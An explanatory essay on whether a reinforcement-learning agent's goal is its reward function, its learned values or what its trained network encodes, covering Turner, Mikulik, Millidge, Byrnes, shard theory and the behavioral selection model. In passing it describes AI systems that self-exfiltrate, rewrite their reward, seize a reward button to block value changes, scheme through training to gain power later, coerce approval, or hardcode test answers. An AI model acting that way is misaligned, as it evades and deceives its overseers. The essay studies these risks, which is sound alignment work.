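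The switches also show that a ranking of states can be complicated in two senses. Its shortest description can be long, or computing the values from that description can take a lot of work, and one of these quantities can be tiny when the other is huge. For example, the rule that a state has value if an even number of switches are on is a complete description in about a dozen words, yet a shallow circuit can hardly compute it.

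The exact chess values can be described by a program of modest size, containing the rules of chess, the definition of a win and the backward procedure for filling in the table. Running the program takes a great deal of computation. The Lomonosov tables took six months on a supercomputer. The Syzygy tables, completed in 2018, took five months, and revoof reports that one of the machines ran 384 threads and had more than a terabyte of memory. Dong and colleagues' fractal also has a short description, because they give a formula for it.

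The computation can also be hard in a more formal sense. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, built decision problems around logic puzzles of a type called *NP-complete*. For these puzzles it is easy to check a proposed answer, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. The reward and dynamics of their decision problems are simple, while computing the best policy or the optimal values is NP-complete. They built another class of problems in which the best action is also easy to compute and only the optimal values are hard. An agent in that class could act perfectly without representing the values, so learned values can't be the goal of every capable agent. (Some trained policy networks have no value output at all.)

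If a program ranked positions exactly, we could infer little about the complexity of its goal from the size of its ranking. All 140 terabytes of the table follow from the rules and the reward, just as a long list of the digits of π follows from a short definition. Someone who thinks the goal is to win can accept every entry as a consequence of the rules and that goal. The number of ranked positions therefore doesn't support the claim that the ranking is the goal.

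But trained agents don't have exact values. After three walks through the corridor, the agent's estimates were still well below the correct values. The reward and the layout of the rooms aren't enough to derive those estimates. One would also need to know that the estimates started at 0, that the learning rate was 0.5 and that training stopped after three walks. A chess network's errors similarly depend on its size, its random starting numbers and the games it played.

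If two chess networks are trained on the same reward, but one overvalues positions where its pawns are far advanced, that network will steer towards such positions even in games where doing so loses. Someone who knows only that the networks were rewarded for winning would not predict this behavior and could not explain why the other network lacks it.

At least for a program that learned only by playing itself, the training code and the random numbers it used are in principle a short description that includes the errors. Anyone who ran the code again with those numbers on the same kind of machine could reproduce the network. But this describes how the network came about, and most of it has nothing to do with winning at chess. For an agent that learned in the outside world, the description would have to include everything the agent experienced.

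So any complexity that learned values have in the stronger sense comes from their errors. The two views of the goal also interpret these errors differently. If the goal is the reward function, the network that overrates advanced pawns is mistaken about how to win, whereas if the goal is the state values it has learned, advanced pawns have become part of that goal.

### What the agent consults when it chooses

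The most direct argument for learned values starts from the idea that a goal is what guides an agent's choices. In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes applies this idea to agents that plan ahead and use a critic. A plan produces no reward until the agent carries it out, so the agent generally uses its critic's estimate to decide whether the plan is good. The reward comes afterwards and corrects the critic for next time.

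In familiar situations, training has pushed the critic's estimates close to the rewards that follow. Byrnes expects the two to diverge in unfamiliar situations, which inventive plans lead to almost by definition. If an AI system copied itself out of the laboratory or rewrote its own reward function because its critic favoured the idea, correcting the critic with a low reward afterwards would not undo the result.

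This argument fits MuZero better than AlphaZero, because MuZero relies on learned predictions throughout, while AlphaZero's search uses the true result when it reaches the end of a game.

Byrnes thinks the clearest examples come from people. Many people avoid highly addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would set off a strong reward in the brain, but their learned values lead them not to take it. Some people go further and change what their brains find rewarding. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drugs' effects.

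The heroin example does not settle the question. A state value is a forecast of the whole return, and someone who avoids heroin may be forecasting correctly that addiction would lose them more reward over the years than the drug would bring. The learned value then leads them to give up the next reward for the sake of later ones, as a defender of the reward view would expect. If people also refused a drug that they knew would raise their total reward over a lifetime, that would favour learned values over return. Some people probably would refuse it, but avoiding ordinary addictive drugs doesn't show this.

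The corridor allows a more controlled version of the argument. Suppose training has finished, the learning algorithm is off, and the agent takes the action with the higher stored value. In room 1 these values are 0.81 for stepping forward and 0.73 for stepping back. If an engineer overwrites the 0.73 with 0.95, the agent steps back every time it is in room 1, bumps into the wall, and never leaves. If the engineer instead changes or deletes the reward function, the agent walks to the exit as before. We usually find out what controls a machine by changing one part and watching what happens, and by that standard the stored values control this agent, not the reward function.

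However, the stored values contain a record of the reward. The 1.00 for stepping forward from room 3 is the reward for entering the exit. A chess table that gives distances to mate has a similar entry, because it lists checkmate at a distance of 0, ahead of every other position. A program can force checkmate with such a table although it has no reward function and never learned anything. Someone could say that the program's goal is the ranking, or that its goal is the position at the top and the other entries show how to reach it.

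### Goals for an open world

The designers of a chess program can write down its reward function because the rules settle what counts as a win and the program always describes the board in the same way. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that designers can't do this for an agent with a complex goal in the real world. An agent that plans needs a function that can score any future it might imagine. Many discussions of advanced AI assume that the agent comes with a finished function like this, but Millidge thinks building one is probably impossible.

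His test case is a machine meant to make as many paperclips as possible. He considers two possible inputs to the function. The first is what the machine observes. The score then depends on the paperclips in view, so the machine loses points whenever it looks away and does well by staring at the paperclips it already has. The same world also gets a different score if the machine gains a camera or one breaks.

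The other candidate is the agent's internal estimate of the state of the world, which can include paperclips that are out of sight. To write a function of that estimate, the designers would have to know in advance how the finished agent will represent paperclips. The agent may also reorganise its representations as it learns, so that a fixed function no longer matches them. Millidge concludes that the agent will have to learn its function from examples. The function will then depend on the agent's experience, and it will go wrong in unfamiliar cases, as other learned functions do. He acknowledges that he can't prove any of this.

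The argument supports the claim that the agent's goal is something it has learned, but not yet the claim that the goal is its state values. An agent could learn what counts as a good outcome and compute everything else. In the corridor, such an agent would learn that entering the exit gives 1 and that other steps give 0, and it could plan its way out without storing a value for any room. It would need learned values only if its plans stopped short of the exit. In an open world, every plan stops somewhere, so the agent needs an estimate of what comes after. Chess programs had this problem long before they used machine learning. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored the positions at the end of its search with a formula written by people. AlphaZero replaced such formulas with a neural network.

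Millidge also points out that a planner tends to find plans that the learned function overrates, because it looks for the plan with the highest score. He expects an agent that pushes this too far to act incoherently, because it would be chasing noise in its own estimates, and he thinks this would limit what it could achieve. But an agent can maximise a faulty function consistently. If the function wrongly gave its highest score to a warehouse full of staples, the agent would competently collect staples. Such errors seem more like malfunctions when they are scattered, since the agent would change direction with each plan, and more like goals when a single large, stable error gives it something definite to pursue.

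### Computing answers and storing them

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge borrows a distinction from Bayesian statistics that explains why the reward seems like the natural goal for some agents and learned values for others. *Direct optimization* finds the best answer to the problem at hand by scoring possible answers. *Amortized optimization* uses many examples to learn a function that goes straight from problems to answers, which spreads the work of training over all the later uses. In reinforcement learning, a planner that scores whole courses of action is a direct optimizer, and model-free methods are amortized.

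In the corridor, a direct optimizer in room 1 would simulate sequences of steps, add up the discounted reward for each and find that three steps forward give the highest total, 0.81. It would repeat this work each time it had to choose, while an amortized optimizer would look up two stored numbers. Planning takes more computation at the moment of choice, but it adapts as soon as the agent's map changes, whereas the agent has to relearn stored numbers.

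A chess tablebase also stores answers, but only for the positions it contains. A neural network outputs scores even for positions that weren't in its training data. This makes it useful in the middle of a game, where nearly every position is new, but it also introduces errors.

A direct optimizer has a separate part that holds its objective. If an engineer changed that objective from "1 for a win" to "1 for a loss", the program would start trying to lose on its next move. An amortized agent has no such part. The influence of the old reward is spread over all its stored values, so the engineer would have to change the reward and retrain the agent. The reward function is therefore a good candidate for the goal of a direct optimizer, but a poor one for the goal of an amortized agent that has finished learning.

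Many systems combine direct and amortized optimization. AlphaZero's search is a form of direct optimization, but for most of the game it scores positions with learned values, so its objective is mostly learned. Millidge's argument about open worlds applies even more strongly to direct optimizers than to amortized ones, because a planner has to score outcomes it has only predicted, for which the environment has given it no reward.

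Combining planning with stored values also makes it harder to say where the ranking is. Dong and colleagues studied an agent that plans k steps ahead and uses stored action values beyond that. In their binary-digit world, each extra step of planning halves the number of pieces the stored values need, so values with 2^(H−k+1) pieces are enough for perfect behaviour. In the random world where the best policy had 765 pieces, three steps of planning were enough for a nearly optimal return. The ranking that guides such an agent's choices is much finer than the one it stores, and part of it exists only while the agent is deciding. So if the goal is the ranking that guides choice, reading the stored values won't always reveal it.

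### A forecast of something else

The main objection to this view is that a state value is, by definition, a forecast of return. An investor who buys shares because she expects their price to rise wants the profit, and it would be odd to call a high forecast her goal. Philosophers distinguish *terminal* goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from *instrumental* ones, which it wants as a means to something else. A rook is worth having in chess because it helps a player win, and room 2 is worth entering because it leads to room 3. Learned values combine the worth of the end with the worth of the means, without separating the two. An agent given these values as its rewards might behave quite differently from the original agent.

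A forecast also holds for only one environment. Under the fifty-move rule in chess, a player can claim a draw if each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. In one seven-piece endgame, according to revoof, the stronger side needs 1,034 half-moves, or 517 moves by each player, to force a winning capture. This position is a win without the rule and a draw with it. For this reason, the Syzygy tables store the distance to the next winning capture, pawn move or checkmate rather than the distance to mate. The reward for winning is the same with or without the rule. As with the moved exit in the corridor, it is more natural to say that the rule made the old goal harder to reach than to say that it gave every chess program a new goal.

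Values depend on the policy as well. The entries in a tablebase assume perfect play, and a position listed as lost may be an easy win against a beginner. As a learning agent improves, the return it can expect from each position changes, so its estimates must change too. If these estimates were its goal, its goal would change slightly with every game, even though the agent seems only to have become better at winning.

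The best reply is that although values start out as forecasts, something is only a forecast if it changes when events contradict it. A value that is never checked against events again still steers the agent's choices but no longer responds to what it was supposed to predict, so it works as a preference.

In room 1, the action value for stepping back was overwritten with 0.95. With the learning algorithm on and a learning rate of 0.5, four bumps into the wall lower that value to about 0.90, 0.86, 0.815 and 0.77 in turn. The agent then turns round and leaves, because the value has fallen below the 0.81 for stepping forward. In this case 0.95 was a bad forecast that experience corrected. With learning off, the value stays at 0.95 and the agent stays at the wall for good, just as it would if it preferred walls.

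Continued learning tends to remove values that the reward doesn't support. Byrnes gives the example of someone who dislikes spiders. If the brain's reward function produces a negative reward at the sight of a large spider, the learned dislike will at first extend to a spider that the person knows is nearby but can't see, because the two situations are so similar. But if the unseen spider never brings a negative reward, the learning algorithm will eventually distinguish the two situations, and the person will be able to feel better by closing their eyes. People don't work like this, so Byrnes infers that the brain must produce real negative rewards for spiders that a person only believes are there. If he is right about how such learning works, a learned value that goes beyond the reward can last only where further learning doesn't correct it.

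One way for that to happen is for an engineer to switch off learning, as in the corridor. Byrnes discusses doing something like this on purpose, because an agent whose desires fit its reward function too closely will exploit any flaw in it. If human approval were part of the reward, for example, the agent might coerce people into approving. He thinks stopping all updates at a set time would be too crude, but blocking certain kinds of update in certain situations might help. He also warns that the agent's desires would then depend on the path its training had taken. The proposal makes sense only if the values left in place when the updates stop are, or at least determine, what the agent goes on to want.

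An agent's own behaviour can also keep a value from being corrected, even while the agent is still learning. Someone who never tries a drug never receives the reward that would revise their low opinion of it. An agent in the corridor that rated an untried door very poorly would avoid it and never find out what was behind it. Habits in animals may be a related case, since they can persist after what they once obtained has lost its worth.

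A weakness of the reply is that values can be unchecked without forming a preference for anything in particular. Suppose the engineer leaves room 1 alone and overwrites the action value for stepping back from room 2, again with 0.95. With learning off, the agent steps forward from room 1 because 0.81 is more than 0.73, and steps back from room 2 because 0.95 is more than 0.90. It goes back and forth between the two rooms forever and never reaches room 3, although it still gives room 3 its highest value. The values control the agent as completely as before, but it is hard to name an outcome it is trying to bring about.

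One could say that an agent that keeps going back and forth between the same states likes doing so. Byrnes retells a story about a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, pays another cent to swap back, and so on. The customer seems to be wasting money, unless he enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen. If preferences can be about whole histories, any behaviour fits some preference, even the behaviour of an agent whose values are full of random errors. Calling the values the goal then adds nothing to a record of what the agent did. The claim has more content when the agent's values are consistent enough that it reaches the states it ranks highest from many different starting points. Training tends to produce that consistency in situations like the ones the agent has practised, but guarantees much less in new ones.

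## The case that the goal is whatever the trained network encodes

On the remaining view, an agent's goal is whatever its trained network pursues, if it pursues anything. That could be the reward, a ranking of states like the one a critic learns, or something that appears nowhere in the training code. This view naturally suits policy networks that run without a critic.

### Optimized for reward without optimizing for it

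Vladimir Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) starts from the difference between being optimized for something and optimizing for it. A system optimized for something may have a different goal, or none. Manufacturers have optimized bottle caps to seal bottles, but a bottle cap isn't trying to do anything. Evolution optimized humans for replication, but people want things that tend to go with it, such as a family or a legacy. If they wanted replication itself, Mikulik points out, many more would donate sperm or eggs.

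He applies this to an agent that learns to find its way out of mazes. It gets a reward for reaching the exit door, which is red in every training maze. Its designers then stop the training and put it in new mazes, where the exit doors are blue and some other objects are red. The agent might still go to the exits, it might break down and walk into walls, or it might skilfully find a red object in every maze and never leave. An agent that goes to the exits and an agent that goes to red objects seem to have different goals, although both were trained with the same reward.

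Mikulik expects such differences between goal and reward. Many objectives lead to the same behaviour in training, and the reward does not favour any one of them. An agent with limited computing power may also do better by pursuing a convenient stand-in for the reward.

Mikulik also argues that an agent can't pursue something it has no direct access to. The reward adjusts the policy between actions, but the policy chooses each action without using the reward. This argument is too strong as it stands. A driver can head for a station she can't see because she has an idea of what and where it is, and a network could pursue reward through an internal representation of it. Mikulik allows for this when he writes that the network's objective may, at best, represent the reward accurately. His argument does show that we can't determine the goal just by looking at the reward function in the training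 code or at a discarded critic, since the policy has access to neither.

### What a policy-gradient update changes

In July 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner took the argument further in *Reward is not the optimization target*. While writing his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, he had believed that a trained agent tries to maximise its reward. He now argued that training will not generally produce *reward optimizers*, which he defines as agents that get a lot of reward and reliably prefer reward without the task done to the task done without reward. An agent can meet this definition without having any internal concept of reward.

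He had in mind *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly so that actions followed by a high return become more likely. The simplest is REINFORCE, from 1992. PPO, a refinement from 2017, became a standard way of training language models on human feedback. After each action, REINFORCE applies the rule

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is all the network's adjustable numbers, π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the action it took, and G is the return that followed. The last factor is the direction in which a small change to θ raises that probability fastest. The return only determines how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if it is negative. In the standard set-up, the network never receives G as an input.

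A small network shows how this affects the computations behind an action. Suppose the agent in Mikulik's maze has three detectors: one for doors, one for red things and one for things it expects to bring reward. Each outputs 1 when active and 0 otherwise. The agent multiplies each output by a weight, adds the results to get a score z, and approaches the object in front of it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). All three weights start at 0, so p starts at 0.5.

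The agent faces a red door. It has no expectations about reward yet, so the third detector outputs 0. It approaches, leaves the maze and gets a return of 1. For this network, the rule changes each weight by

α · G · (1 − p) · (output of that detector)

With α = 1, the weights for doors and red things rise to 0.5, and the weight for expected reward stays at 0. A second success raises the first two weights to about 0.77 and the probability of approaching a red door to 0.82. The reward has strengthened only the two detectors that contributed to the action. This illustrates Turner's main point that reward strengthens whatever led to it, which may have nothing to do with reward.

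In the new mazes, a blue door and a red object that isn't a door both get a score of 0.77, so the agent is equally likely to approach either. If the red detector had output 2 instead of 1, a single success would have given the red object a score of 2 and the blue door a score of 0.5. The agent would then prefer red things because it detects redness more strongly than doors, although the reward was for leaving the maze.

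The small network's detectors never change, whereas in a real network with many layers, an update can change what a detector responds to as well as how much weight it gets. Turner's essay originally claimed that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but he corrected this in November 2022 because reward can also create new computations. He still thinks networks change most easily in ways that use concepts they already have. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals.

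### Pizza, rubbish and the button

Turner gives the example of a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste of the first bite releases reward in the brain, and learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as that it would be fun to see friends or that the pizza shop is nearby. None of these thoughts is about reward. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning would have strengthened that thought, and after enough such meals the person might care mainly about reward. Turner accepts that this can happen, but he thinks the most direct way for it to happen requires thoughts about reward to already be guiding the person's decisions.

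In the other example, a human trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Turner thinks the word "reward" misleadingly suggests pleasure, so he calls what the button delivers a *cognition-updater*. If the robot worked out what the button does, it could press the button itself and strengthen its own tendency to press it. But training has only strengthened its ways of dealing with rubbish, so it has no reason to want that.

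The robot may even have a reason to avoid the button. If it wants rubbish put away, it can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and neglects rubbish. Turner thinks this is why people usually avoid *wireheading*, or directly stimulating their own reward systems. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, says the robot might still want to control the button so that nobody could change its values in ways it wouldn't endorse.

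The first part of the example works for a robot with only simple rules, such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the picture, grab it". The second requires a robot that cares how much rubbish will be put away in future and plans accordingly. A robot with only the simple rules would neither seize the button on purpose nor protect itself from it. If it bumped into the button, the next update would make it more likely to do so again. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict the effects of pressing it.

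People don't fit Turner's account perfectly. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. He concludes that people are weakly motivated by experiences for their own sake, but he also doubts that pleasure is the same as the brain's learning signal.

### Why success at getting reward does not settle the goal

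Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to the best possible policy for the reward function, which might seem to guarantee a reward optimizer. One of these, *value iteration*, repeatedly recalculates the value of every state from the values of the states next to it. Suppose room 1 in the corridor has a side door with a reward of 100 behind it. Value iteration gives room 1 a value of 100, room 2 90 and room 3 81, so an agent that uses these values turns back even when it is one step from the ordinary exit.

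In Turner's version, the reward behind the side door is cocaine on the other side of the world. If the proofs applied to people, learning would force them to travel there and take it. But value iteration starts with a complete model of the environment, including every reward. Algorithms that learn by trial and error generally need to try every action in every state repeatedly before such a proof applies. A real agent that tried everything even once would soon destroy itself, and an agent that has never opened the side door has had no update from the reward behind it.

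The proofs therefore don't show that real training produces reward optimizers. But an agent can learn about a reward without receiving it. People who have never tried cocaine know about it from reading, and an agent that plans might work out what is behind a door it has never opened.

Another argument for the reward view is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that aim at reward. Turner, like Mikulik, replies that evolution selected for replication without producing animals that aim to replicate.

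He also argues that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent in a maze gets a reward exactly when it reaches the exit, selecting for reward also selects for reaching exits. If the exit is the only red thing in the maze, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red things. An agent that aims at reward, one that aims at exits and one that aims at red things all get the same return, so selection can't favour the one that aims at reward.

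This depends on the correlation being perfect. Suppose that in 5% of the training mazes the exit is blue and there is a red object elsewhere. The agent that aims at red things now averages a reward of 0.95, the other two agents average 1, and training will tend to weaken the preference for red. Suppose the sensor that detects exits also sometimes gives the reward when the agent stands beside the door. An agent that aims at setting off the sensor then has an advantage over one that aims at leaving. As training becomes more varied and faulty, fewer substitute goals match the reward, and only the goal of getting the reward itself is guaranteed to match it.

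### Three claims about reward

In December 2025 Turner returned to his essay and separated three claims in it. The first is that reward is not by definition what an agent optimizes for. One commenter on the essay did treat it as a definition, writing that an agent that doesn't optimize for reward isn't a reinforcement learning agent. Turner also describes challenging Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, over a talk that presented reinforcement learning as training agents to maximise reward. A reader suggested that Bengio might have meant what the training process searches for, while Turner meant what the finished policy tries to do, but Turner thought Bengio had meant the policy too. Another commenter recommended always specifying whether the target belongs to the algorithm or to the policy. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) draws a related distinction between success metrics and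 target states.

This claim counts only against arguments that settle the question by definition, whether they define the goal as the reward function or as the learned values.

Turner's second claim is that reward functions don't represent goals in realistic settings. He sees reward as a schedule for strengthening computations, not as a measure of how good an outcome is. His clearest example is that designers add rewards for signs of progress they don't value for their own sake.

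This counts against the reward view, because a rule that doesn't measure how good outcomes are is a poor candidate for a goal. But Bowling and colleagues' result means one can always read a Markov reward function as a goal, so Turner has to show that this reading is wrong about the designer or the agent. The claim does little to weaken the learned-values view, because an agent that chooses by its stored values is guided by them whether or not the rewards that produced them measured how good outcomes were.

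The third claim is a prediction that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily pursue the reward signal. This is compatible with Schroeder's theory of desire, because an agent can want what triggers the signal without wanting the signal itself. A commenter on *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a 2023 reply to Turner, similarly suggested that an AI might maximise something close to the function that trained it without trying to maximise the number that its reward module outputs.

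The third claim does not count against learned values either, but it limits what they can be like. An agent guided by learned values that correctly forecast the reward for pressing the button would press it and leave the rubbish where it was, which would make it a reward optimizer by Turner's definition. So if the prediction is right, an agent's learned values will be wrong about such cases, won't cover them, or won't guide the agent.

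Turner does not count ordinary cheating as evidence against this claim. A language model that writes the expected answers into its program to pass a test is specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal task in an unintended way. It can do this without having reward as its goal. Turner has also stated what experimental result would prove him wrong.

The main difficulty for the learned-values view comes from the kind of system Turner was discussing, not from any of the three claims. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, and a policy trained this way can act without using any estimate of value.

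### The argument that Turner withdrew

In 2022 Turner gave another reason to expect that agents would not come to pursue reward. He thought reward-seeking thoughts would probably have to be strengthened early in training for reward to become a system's main goal, but an agent at that stage would not yet know what reward is. By the time it found out, it would have other goals. Similarly, people care about their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. When readers asked why an early agent wouldn't think about reward, Turner replied that one might as well ask why a robot that works in a blue room wouldn't think about blue walls.

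He has since withdrawn this argument because it is wrong about language models. These models learn to predict enormous amounts of human text before reinforcement learning begins. That text includes discussion of reward and of AI systems that seek it, so reward-seeking thoughts may be available from the first reinforcement learning update.

In the small network from the maze, this would mean that the third detector is active when the agent first meets a red door. Its weight would then rise to 0.5 along with the other two, and the agent would be drawn to anything it expected to bring reward, as well as to doors and red things. The same update rule strengthens reward-seeking this time because reward-seeking contributed to the action.

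Turner gives two further reasons for now considering reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022. Models may have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems always seek reward, and may act on it once they see themselves as clever AI systems. He also thinks someone could easily produce a reward optimizer on purpose, perhaps just by telling a model to be one. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously, but without the withdrawn argument he has less reason to expect other motives to develop first.

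### Systems that plan

The writer Gwern Branwen objects that Turner's argument fits only a narrow class of systems and that programs such as AlphaZero do optimize for reward. If AlphaZero's search could run long enough, it would cover the whole game, every line of play would end in a true result, and errors in the network's estimates would no longer matter. On this view, the network stores precomputed answers that speed up the search without changing what it computes. Gwern also notes that when such programs are ahead, they give up pieces or territory to make the win safer, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

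Turner agrees that a system optimizes for reward if it mostly works by searching for actions that score well on the reward itself. The extreme case is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that considers every computable model of its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner says AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he knows of no real training method that approaches AIXI as it improves. He doesn't think AlphaZero optimizes for reward, because its search mostly relies on learned estimates. He suggests that it pursues something that accompanied reward in training, "like winning or capturing pieces or something stranger".

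Turner's list includes winning, which Gwern also thinks is AlphaZero's goal. The sacrifices are evidence against the goal being to capture pieces, but they don't show whether the program aims at winning or at the reward for winning. AlphaZero's moves can affect the reward only through the result of the game, so it never has to choose between the two. The disagreement is therefore partly about which of them to call the goal. The rest is about whether to judge the program by what its search would do with unlimited time or by what it does in the time it has, which can be different moves in the opening.

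Gwern has another objection, which applies even to model-free training. REINFORCE can train a network with no inputs to pull the left of two levers when only that one gives a reward. If the training then stops and the reward moves to the right lever, the network goes on pulling the left one forever. REINFORCE can also train a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, on machines where the reward moves between levers from time to time. Even with its weights frozen, this network changes levers after a few pulls without reward.

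A short calculation shows why it might wait. Suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the odds that the levers have just switched are 1 to 99. Failure is four times as likely on the bad lever as on the good one, so each failure multiplies the odds by four. After three failures they are 64 to 99, and after four they are 256 to 99. Ignoring the small chance of another switch in the meantime, an agent maximizing reward should therefore change levers after the fourth failure. A network with memory can learn to behave as though it made this calculation, even though the algorithm that trained it contains no model of the levers.

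This is a counterexample to any claim that model-free training can't produce a system that tracks reward. It also falls outside Mikulik's argument about access, which he says applies to the standard way of using reward, because here the policy receives the reward as an input. The example doesn't show that the network would prefer reward to a completed task, because its only task is to pull levers for reward. But an agent trained this way on many tasks, each with its own rule for earning reward, would have practised finding out what brings reward and then doing it.

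### Motives that fit the reward

Turner's argument about selection allows for many different motives, as long as they all lead to high reward. According to one commenter on his essay, a system that understands the world well will usually get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first approach over time. The faulty exit sensor is a small example of this. Whenever human graders make mistakes, an agent that predicts the grade gets more reward than one that does the work as intended.

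The behavioral selection model, introduced in a December 2025 forum post, generalizes this reasoning. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* defines a *cognitive pattern* as a part of the system's thinking that drives behaviour, and explains how to trace the consequences of the actions it leads to in training. One consequence may be that training keeps the pattern, so that it still influences the system after deployment. The model predicts that patterns whose actions do most to preserve them are more likely to survive.

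Very different motives pass this test. *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or something closely tied to surviving selection, for its own sake. *Schemers* have some other long-term goal, and get reward in training so that they will later have the power to pursue it. *Kludges* are collections of narrower motives that happen to score well in training, such as flattering the user or writing the expected test answers into a program. At their best, all three behave the same way during training, but they may behave very differently afterwards. A capable fitness-seeker has a reason to look for new ways of getting reward, whereas a kludge is unlikely to pursue a strategy very different from anything in its training.

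The 2023 reply to Turner contains a thought experiment that resembles the schemer. Aliens train a captive human to predict alien text, and operate on the human's brain after each wrong answer. The human notices that the answers are in plain sight and copies them. The captive gets an excellent score, but wants it only to avoid the operations or finish the training sooner. A commenter objected that a network, unlike the human, starts with no goals of its own. That objection is weaker for a language model, which has learned a great deal about human goals before reinforcement learning begins.

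So selection favours motives that fit the reward closely, but a desire for reward is only one of them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues for taking that desire seriously because reward is a simple goal and the agent doesn't need extra reasoning to connect it with scoring well. The same is true of several nearby goals. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection, which may be the main influence on what AI systems want. A system that thinks about its own motives could change them in ways that selection in training doesn't predict.

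Researchers also select among training methods. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts a narrow version of Turner's claims, that a trained policy doesn't necessarily act to maximise its reward function. But the researchers who design the algorithms want systems that get high reward, and they keep the methods that succeed. The reply predicts that Dreamer, a powerful method that works in many environments, would produce policies that look more like reward maximisers than those from weaker methods. A commenter who appears to be Turner responds that this pressure is probably too weak to make policies care about reward.

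Researchers mostly compare methods by score, which doesn't distinguish an agent that pursues reward from one that pursues what the reward was given for. But they also prefer a single system that does well across many tasks without retraining. One way to build such a system is to let it observe its rewards and adapt, as the network with the levers did. Selecting for generality could therefore favour agents that pursue reward, even if selecting for high scores alone does not.

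### What it means for a network to encode a goal

A trained policy network is a long list of numbers, none of them labelled as a goal. Mikulik describes two ways of looking for one. The behavioural approach ignores the network's internals and infers its goal from the outcomes it repeatedly brings about. The internal approach tries to work out what algorithm the network is running. Mikulik prefers the internal approach because he finds that an account of how a system decides explains more than a generalisation about what it does, but he admits that nobody has a precise definition of what to look for.

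The easiest case would be a network that contains its own planner, with one part that represents an outcome and another that searches for ways to reach it. Mikulik and his co-authors call such a system a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. Mikulik uses "optimizer" loosely, for anything that competently pursues a goal, even if it doesn't always find the best action. An engineer who located this objective could change the network's behaviour by changing the objective, as with any direct optimizer.

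Many networks may not encode a goal this neatly. In 2022, Pope and Turner proposed an alternative called *shard theory*, as an account of human values that might also apply to AI. A *shard* is a group of computations that similar rewards strengthened in the past and that influences decisions in situations like those where the rewards came. The rubbish robot might have one shard that favours picking up litter it sees and another that favours standing still when a child is near. It picks up a bottle in an empty kitchen but waits if a child is in the room, because the shard for standing still is stronger in that situation. No part of the network compares a clean floor with an undisturbed child.

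Such a system might not have any consistent ranking of outcomes. Suppose the robot chooses sweeping up broken glass over emptying the bin, and emptying the bin over watering the plants. Given a choice between the glass and the plants, however, it waters the plants, because the combination resembles the greenhouse where it learned to water and so the watering shard controls its behavior. These circular preferences violate the transitivity axiom, so neither a reward function over the three outcomes nor a single set of values for them could be the robot's goal. Counting "watering while there is glass on the floor" as a separate outcome could restore a consistent ranking, but with enough exceptions like this the ranking becomes a list of what the robot does.

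Whether a shard counts as a goal depends on how the robot behaves when circumstances change. Suppose someone moves the bin to another room. If the robot carries the bottle to the old spot and drops it, the shard is a habit. If the robot searches for the bin, asks where it is or finds another one, it is natural to say that the robot wants the bottle in a bin, even if it wants this only when it has seen litter. Human goals depend on context too. A person can sincerely want to finish a novel and still go a whole workday without thinking about it.

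Turner's argument about updates explains more easily how training could produce the habit than how it could produce the search. When he writes that training strengthens computations which steer the robot towards a future with the rubbish put away, he assumes that the habit has developed into something more flexible. That may well happen, since flexible behaviour gets more reward when bins move around during training, but the update rule alone does not guarantee it. Turner has since become less confident that policy networks will be agents in their own right. The 2023 reply goes further and expresses doubt that any AI system of its time clearly had values at all. If that was correct, those systems were like the bottle cap, because training had optimized them without giving them a goal.

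A language model's goal may instead belong to a character it simulates. According to Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a language model learns from human text to portray many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI system behaves. The Assistant may want to help the person it is talking to, but the same network could play a villain with opposite aims if a user asked for a story. The network would then encode many goals, and the context would determine which of them guides its behaviour. Anthropic is less sure whether this is the whole explanation, or whether later training also gives the network goals that don't belong to any character. It also notes that the account may become less accurate as that training gets longer and more intensive.

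## Views that give reward and learned values different roles

The reward function, the learned values and the network's own aims are rival answers only if "goal" has a single meaning. In his December 2025 post *Two notions of a goal*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that people use the word for two things, an agent's *target states* and its *success metric*. Target states are the outcomes the agent's actions aim at. The success metric is the quantity by which the agent learns which outcomes to aim at. For someone buying an ice cream, the target state might be eating it, and the success metric might be the value that the brain's reward signal conveys when they eat it.

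In the corridor, the target state is the exit and the success metric is the reward. When the exit moves to the other end, the agent has to learn a new target state, but its success metric stays the same. So its goal changes if "goal" means the target state, but not if it means the metric.

"Success" here means success for the agent, not for its designer. The distinction differs from the one between terminal and instrumental goals. If a mathematician studies a new field in order to prove a conjecture, proving the conjecture is a terminal goal and studying the field is an instrumental one, but both are target states. De Font-Reaulx thinks these labels fit only agents that plan. A fruit fly can learn from rewards but can't plan, so its target states are neither terminal nor instrumental.

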